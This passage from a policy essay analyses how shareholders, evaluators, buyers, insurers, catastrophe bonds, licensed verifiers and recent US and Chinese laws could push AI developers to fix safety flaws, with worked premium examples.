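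Outside shareholders also have little power over Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that a special class of shares lets the founders largely run the company, and that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the sale. It could therefore ignore a lower share price for some time. But it had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, so it will probably need to raise money from investors or lenders again.

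Anthropic sometimes gives up business for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a reply from the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that lists strict filters against biological misuse among the measures that lost it business. Founder control could protect such choices from shareholders who want faster growth, but it would equally protect a decision to leave a flaw unfixed.

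### Speed, information and power

The groups differ most in whether they can impose a cost on the firm before a loss occurs. The times in the table are rough and come mainly from the cases above.

| Group | Time to respond | What they know | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Up to a year or more | The firm's procedures and a sample of its records | Report exceptions or withhold a certificate |
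| Evaluators such as METR | About two to three months | Internal evidence, if the developer shares it | Publish their judgment |
| Large buyers | Weeks to months | Suppliers' answers and their own tests | Delay, refuse or change a contract |
| Consumers | Often never | News and breach notices | Leave |
| Shareholders | Minutes to days | Public information | Sell, or vote if their votes count |
| Credit raters | Often months or years after an incident | Public information and talks with managers | Raise the cost of borrowing |

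Shareholders react fastest by far, but they respond to what is public and what will cost the company money. METR had much better information about Anthropic but could not charge it for a weakness. Large buyers come closest to having both information and power, because they can test a product themselves and make payment depend on a repair, as Amazon did by delaying its rollout.

A small buyer can't do this alone, but it could use somebody else's findings. If the retailer and thousands of similar firms relied on one evaluator's review, each could insist on a contract that let it leave without penalty if the developer failed to deal with a serious finding within, say, 60 days. The developer would then risk losing many customers over one neglected flaw. This would work only if the evaluator were free to publish the finding and the customers could switch to a supplier whose model didn't have the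 same flaw.

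## Proposals to govern AI through insurance

Insurers, like customers, could act together on one evaluator's findings. Several proposals would have insurers test AI systems, set safety conditions and charge risky developers more, which would make insurers something like private regulators. To do this well, insurers would have to tell careful firms from careless ones and treat them differently.

### Why Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to fail

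Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers can do this, mainly because of what happened in cyber insurance. They first argue that cyber insurers' data were sparse and soon out of date, because for years firms rarely had to report any cyberattack except a breach of personal data, and criminals kept changing their methods. Most AI incidents also go unreported, except visible ones such as self-driving car crashes. A firm may never learn that an attacker used AI to write the malware that hit it.

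Insurers that lack good data could inspect each firm, but few employ the experts needed to inspect AI systems, and customers may prefer a competitor that asks fewer questions. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore expect insurers to base premiums on revenue and sector, so a firm that spends on safety would save little on its premium. They also think insurers won't know which safeguards to require, since experts agree on little beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. The risk of many claims at once could also make insurers avoid selling large policies, and some developers may then ignore the largest risks.

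Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers would help AI companies limit their legal liability but wouldn't make AI systems much safer. They want governments to start requiring reports of risks and incidents early, and they praise California for doing so in 2025 after its governor had vetoed a bill that relied more on liability. They think the US could have required reporting of cyberattacks 20 years ago if regulators hadn't expected insurers to collect the data. They admit that regulators would also struggle to choose the right safeguards, so their case for reporting is stronger than their case for any particular safety rule.

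The evidence from cyber insurance supports most of this. Outside scans helped insurers turn away many of the riskiest firms, but rarely affected prices.

### Trout's reply

Trout agrees that insurers may be unable to price each company's precautions, but argues that even crude prices can reduce harm. If a premium rises with the scale of a developer's business, the developer pays more as it exposes more people to risk. Trout works at AIUC but completed the research before joining, without funding from the company.

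Suppose a developer could earn $60 a year from each new user of a product, but each user adds $80 a year in expected harm. A premium of $80 a user would rightly stop the developer from expanding. Now suppose a repair costing $10 a user would cut the expected harm to $30. Expanding would then create a net benefit of $20 a user. But if the insurer bases the premium only on the number of users, it stays at $80 a user, and the developer neither repairs the product nor expands. Crude pricing can restrain deployment, as Trout says, but it doesn't reward the repair.

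The developer might get a small reward if its insurer noticed that risk had fallen across the industry. With five equally large developers, a repair that cut one developer's expected harm by $50 a user would lower the industry average by $10 a user. The developer would get back a fifth of the saving, and its four competitors would get the rest.

Trout also points out that insurers can require a precaution without knowing how much it is worth. Cyber insurers did this with multi-factor authentication, and AI insurers could require certain defences against prompt injection. The cyber example is only partly encouraging, because many firms that said they had multi-factor authentication had set it up badly. Trout's better answer to the shortage of data is that an insurer can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor.

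Trout also supports reporting rules and expects the market to handle catastrophic risks badly unless governments intervene. The two sides differ mainly over whether a well-designed intervention could make insurers useful.

### Compulsory cover for frontier developers

The largest AI developers can't buy as much insurance as they want. CSIS reports that OpenAI has roughly $300 million in cover. According to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead.

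Trout proposes a legal requirement to carry insurance, but warns that a broad one would achieve little. If many firms had to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm, insurers would compete for the business, wait for claims before refining their prices, and exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed. The biggest developers would use pure captives, insurers that cover only their owner and are too dependent on it to be a real check on safety.

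Trout would instead require only the few leading developers to buy cover, with a limit of about $2 billion or more. The cover would apply to named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or an attack with biological weapons. The insurer would need a strong financial rating, and pure captives would not qualify.

Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell that much cover. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. If developers didn't form one, the government could force insurers to cover them through a shared pool. The US nuclear power industry relies on both a mutual and a pool.

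A mutual could borrow engineers from its members and base its prices on its own study of their models. With so few customers, it could respond quickly to a disclosed flaw, although Trout doesn't specify how often it would have to reassess a model. Insurers told Trout that smaller policies cost 6% to 10% of the limit. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost the developers $120 million to $200 million a year. The higher figure is about 0.25% of what Anthropic raised in its share sale.

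A developer's reward for a repair would depend on how the mutual's members divided the cost of claims. Suppose a mutual has five equal members, and one cuts its yearly chance of a $2 billion loss from 1% to 0.5%. The mutual's expected claims fall by $10 million a year, but if members share costs equally, that developer saves only $2 million of this. Risk-based premiums could give it nearly all of the saving, but the members would have to let the mutual rate them against their competitors. They would have some reason to agree, since each would otherwise pay $400 million towards a rival's $2 billion loss.

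Trout finds that most known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals. But AI developers may be less willing than nuclear operators to show their rivals' engineers how their systems work. A mutual with five members also spreads risk poorly, especially if their models share a flaw.

Compulsory insurance could also fail because developers face too little liability. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that premiums won't track the harm a company causes if the company doesn't have to pay for it. Trout largely agrees, and would prefer developers to be liable for catastrophes even without proof of negligence. Under a negligence rule, an insurer that covered the whole industry might gain by keeping safety standards low, because courts often judge a company by what its competitors do.

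No insurance mandate can cover the worst cases. Trout cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the US about $16 trillion, 8,000 times the proposed limit. Trout thinks this gap matters less than it seems, because beyond some level of potential damage, a higher limit would do little to make developers and insurers more careful. Gabriel Weil disagrees in Noema, because a developer still can't be made to pay for damage beyond its assets and insurance.

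Weil would use punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. If an AI system caused $10 million of harm in an incident that had a 1% chance of causing $100 billion, a court could add $1 billion to the award. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still had money. But someone has to suffer a loss before anyone can sue, so the developer would owe nothing for a flaw like EchoLeak, which has no known victims.

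Trout accepts that effective private rules could discourage governments from developing their own expertise in AI, but replies that private and public regulation can support each other, since an industry may police itself more strictly when it fears government intervention. CSIS raises the related concern that insurers are not accountable to voters and care mainly about their own losses. It defends the use of insurance on the grounds that legislation often arrives too late or not at all, as happened with much of cybersecurity.

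### Insurance priced from tests

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how insurers could cover firms that use AI, most of which are much smaller than the frontier developers. It concentrates on AI agents that act with little human oversight, for example by moving money. The 37 co-authors include people from insurers, brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic, though they don't all endorse every claim. Their plan has eight parts: incident data, catastrophe models, standards, contract wording, assessment of applicants, pricing, monitoring and claims handling.

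The pricing part replaces most of the missing claims data with tests:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of a failure, probability is the number of failures per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. Insurers would use hostile tests to find out how badly a system can fail, and realistic tests of its normal work to estimate how often it fails. The company that supplies the model could report how much the customer uses it.

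Suppose the retailer's assistant handles 1 million requests a year. The insurer expects one serious failure in every 100 million requests, costing $5 million, so expected claims are $50,000 a year. With the last three factors set to 1 and a profit margin of 20%, the premium is $62,500. If researchers disclose an attack that doubles the failure rate, the premium rises to $125,000. The premium returns to $62,500 if the retailer repairs the flaw and passes the next test.

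Tests alone can't establish a rate as low as one in 100 million. By the 3/n rule, the insurer would need about 300 million trials without a failure. A hostile test can measure how often an attack succeeds, but the insurer still has to estimate how often attackers will try. The insurer can be more confident about relative changes. If a repair halves the success rate of attacks, the insurer has good reason to halve the part of the price that covers them, even if it is unsure how many attacks to expect.

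Trout and colleagues suggest testing every three months or so, with time for repairs before a second round. A firm that repaired the problem would keep its certificate and its terms, while one that didn't could face a higher premium or lose its cover at renewal. Such testing would greatly shorten the pricing lag, which was 13 to 25 months in the earlier example of the file-transfer server.

Frequent testing would be expensive for small firms. Trout and colleagues hope to reduce the cost by automating the tests and getting data from model and cloud providers, such as which model version a firm uses and whether it has switched off safety filters. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, 2026) explores a similar approach that uses records of what agents did. On 1,000 records of coding work, controls based on the records reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. The records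 were not insurance claims, so the result doesn't show that the method would predict what an insurer pays.

The plan does little about flaws in foundation models. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by a failure of the foundation model, to limit accumulation. The retailer would then bear those losses, and its insurer would have no reason to reward the model's developer for fixing the flaw. The exclusion could also be hard to apply, because a claims adjuster might have to run the same requests on the model without the retailer's settings to find out whether the model or the settings had caused the loss.

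Trout and colleagues cite large differences between cyber insurers as evidence that insurers can reduce losses. Between 2019 and 2020, as ransomware spread, the gap in loss ratios between the best and worst quartiles of large insurers widened from 53 percentage points to 74. They attribute this partly to some insurers selecting customers better and giving them better help with security. But they ranked insurers by their loss ratios, so luck alone would have produced some gap, and a year of heavy losses could easily have widened it. They also cite a German survey in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured firms, compared with 250% across the economy. The survey is more persuasive, although careful firms may have been more likely to buy insurance.

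Firms may also learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. Trout and colleagues propose frequent revisions to both the standards and the attacks used in testing. AIUC updates its standard, AIUC-1, every quarter, while ISO/IEC 42001 will probably change about every five years. Frequent updates make cheating harder, but they also make scores from different years harder to compare.

AIUC has a commercial interest in the whole plan as well as in its own standard. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that some people in the industry think such interests may lead to overstated warnings about AI risk. Trout and colleagues disclose the conflict and say they judged all four standards they compared by the same criteria. AIUC's founders also have close ties to other AI evaluators and critics. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani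 and Kvist, lists Rajiv Dattani as a board member of METR and Rune Kvist as a board member of the Center for AI Safety. Kvist also used to work at Anthropic. These ties bring AIUC expertise but leave fewer outsiders to check its work.

### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes using investors' money to cover damage from AI disasters. Investors would buy a catastrophe bond, and a separate legal entity would hold their money in safe assets. The AI developer would pay them a yearly return, called a coupon. If a defined catastrophe occurred, some or all of the investors' money would go towards paying for the damage.

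Each developer's coupon would depend partly on a Catastrophic Risk Index, a safety score based on independent assessments. A repair could therefore lower the developer's costs once the assessors updated its score. AI Frontiers suggests an expected loss of 2% of the investors' money a year. Investors would demand that 2% plus four to six times that amount for bearing the risk, so the coupon would be 10% to 14%. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could together buy about $350 million to $500 million of cover.

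On these assumptions, the reward for safety could be large. Suppose a developer has $80 million of cover with an expected loss of 2% a year, and investors demand a coupon equal to the expected loss plus five times that amount. The developer pays 12%, or $9.6 million a year. Halving the risk would cut the coupon to 6% and save the developer $4.8 million a year, even though expected payouts would fall by only $0.8 million.

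Investors may not be that generous, because they would still have $80 million tied up. If they demanded nine times the smaller expected loss, the coupon would be 10% and the developer would save only $1.6 million. They may also want extra compensation because an AI disaster would probably lower the value of their technology shares at the same time.

The proposal also needs a clear rule for when the bond pays out. A payout based on court awards would match the damage well but could take years. One based on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would be faster but might not match the harm. The bond could also pay out when losses across the industry pass a threshold, which would avoid arguments over whose system was responsible but weaken each developer's reason to be careful.

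Trout and colleagues doubt that bonds can avoid the difficulties of insurance. AI developers know far more about their systems than investors do, so someone would still have to carry out expensive tests and audits. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber market, partly because investors have to provide all the money in advance. AI Frontiers expects the first bonds to be small, and argues that a failed sale would suggest the risk was higher than people had assumed. But a sale could also fail because investors didn't understand the bonds.

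### Incident reports, licensed verifiers and a backstop

CSIS wants the US government to supply some of what insurers lack, and its first recommendation is a database of AI incidents at NIST. The database would be modelled on an aviation system that has collected confidential reports of near misses since 1976. Most reporting would be voluntary, but companies would have to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff also support compulsory reporting, and Trout and colleagues support it for severe incidents.

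A database could include near misses that never become insurance claims, but it would affect prices only slowly and indirectly. Insurers would have to wait for enough reports, and they couldn't calculate a claim rate from those reports alone, just as they couldn't from the incidents RAND studied. They also couldn't use anonymous reports to give a particular firm a discount. The government would bear most of the cost.

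CSIS argues that companies can share AI incidents more safely than software flaws, because attackers learn nothing useful from hearing that a system invented a medical code. But a report of a successful prompt injection could contain a working attack.

CSIS also wants regulators to set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each kind of policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, phased in a similar rule for cyber risk from 2020. Under the CSIS proposal, firms without AI cover would know that they had to bear the losses themselves, though the declarations wouldn't put a price on any flaw.

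The CSIS report's more ambitious proposal is for independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government would license to check AI systems against measurable standards. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, paid for the report. An insurer could use a verifier's findings to price a policy before any claims were made, provided the verifier checked the system again when somebody disclosed a new flaw.

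CSIS reports Weil's objection that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as banks once shopped for favourable credit ratings. It replies that verifiers would need a licence, and that the state bills bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules would help, but a developer could still pick the most lenient licensed verifier. The pollution experiment in Gujarat suggests that assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common fund would be a stronger safeguard.

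Another problem is that legal protection for verified systems can lower premiums without reducing harm. Suppose a certificate would let the retailer defeat 80% of the claims against it. Its expected damages without staff approvals would fall from $100,000 to $20,000 a year, although its customers would lose just as much as before. The approvals cost $30,000 and halve the risk. With the certificate, they would save the retailer and its insurer only $10,000 a year instead of $50,000, so they wouldn't be worthwhile even if the insurer passed on its whole saving. Weil and Arnold warn more generally that such protection weakens a company's reason to take any precaution the rules don't require.

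CSIS proposes a federal backstop for the largest losses, with Congress preparing it now but introducing it in stages. Private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, and the AI industry would fund a second layer in the low tens of billions of dollars. The government would pay for losses above that.

A government backstop can make developers less careful, since taxpayers bear the worst losses. If the industry layer were $20 billion, a $100 billion catastrophe would cost the government $79.5 billion. A developer that cut the yearly chance of such a catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1% would reduce expected damage by $100 million a year, but insurers and the industry would save only $20.5 million of that.

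Trout and colleagues answer that the government would probably have to help after such a disaster anyway, and that promising help in advance lets it demand premiums and better security in return. This answer is good if the government charges riskier developers more. Trout and colleagues say it did not do this enough in the federal terrorism insurance programme, which they call a subsidy, and they cite evidence that the programme made firms less careful. CSIS says a backstop that never pays out would cost nothing, but CSIS does not account for any precautions developers skip because they expect the backstop to pay.

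Some experts think such proposals are largely unnecessary. According to CSIS, the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI were exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will probably grow, as it did for cyber insurance. CSIS replies that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that better information could help an AI insurance market develop faster. A larger market would help firms recover from losses, but it would not necessarily reward them for repairing flaws.

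### Laws and bills

As CSIS describes them, none of the American measures of 2025 and 2026 would require AI developers to buy insurance, but several would produce information that insurers could use. The table gives their status as of about August 2026.

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Makes large developers report risks and safeguards | Signed September 2025 |
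| Illinois frontier AI law | Requires outside audits, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | Signed July 2026 |
| New York frontier AI law | Requires outside audits | Enacted |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-100 | Licenses up to five verifiers and gives their findings weight in civil cases | Signed 2 June 2026; pilot begins 1 July 2027 |
| Virginia study | Examines licensed verifiers | Ordered April 2026 |
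| Ohio HB 628 | Presumes that verified systems are not liable for the harms checked | In committee |
| California SB 813 | Protects certified systems from some liability | Pending |
| California AB 1405 | Registers and oversees AI auditors | Pending |
| Great American AI Act | Makes the largest developers hire a licensed verifier | Federal discussion draft, released 4 June 2026 |
| Chinese guidelines on technology insurance | Promote insurance for AI and other priority technologies | Issued 2 March 2026 |

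The federal draft would do the most to produce regular information about individual developers. A verifier with access to unredacted documents would examine each large developer within a year and then every six months, and would report any serious weakness. Insurers would benefit only if they could see these reports. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would also block state laws on AI development for three years, which might affect the new audit rules in Illinois and New York.

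China is the only country in the table that directly promotes AI insurance, mainly to speed up the use of AI. In their guidelines, four government bodies call for a national reserve system and pilot zones in three regions. CSIS mentions no link between the price of this insurance and the safety of the insured AI system. Without such a link, cheap cover could have the same weakness as Michigan's old flat-price fund for fuel tanks.

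In July 2025, the European Commission formally withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have set rules for making developers compensate victims. CSIS doubts that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive will lead to many successful claims this decade.

CSIS thinks California's elected insurance commissioner could, without a new law, encourage insurers to lower premiums or restore cover for certified AI systems.
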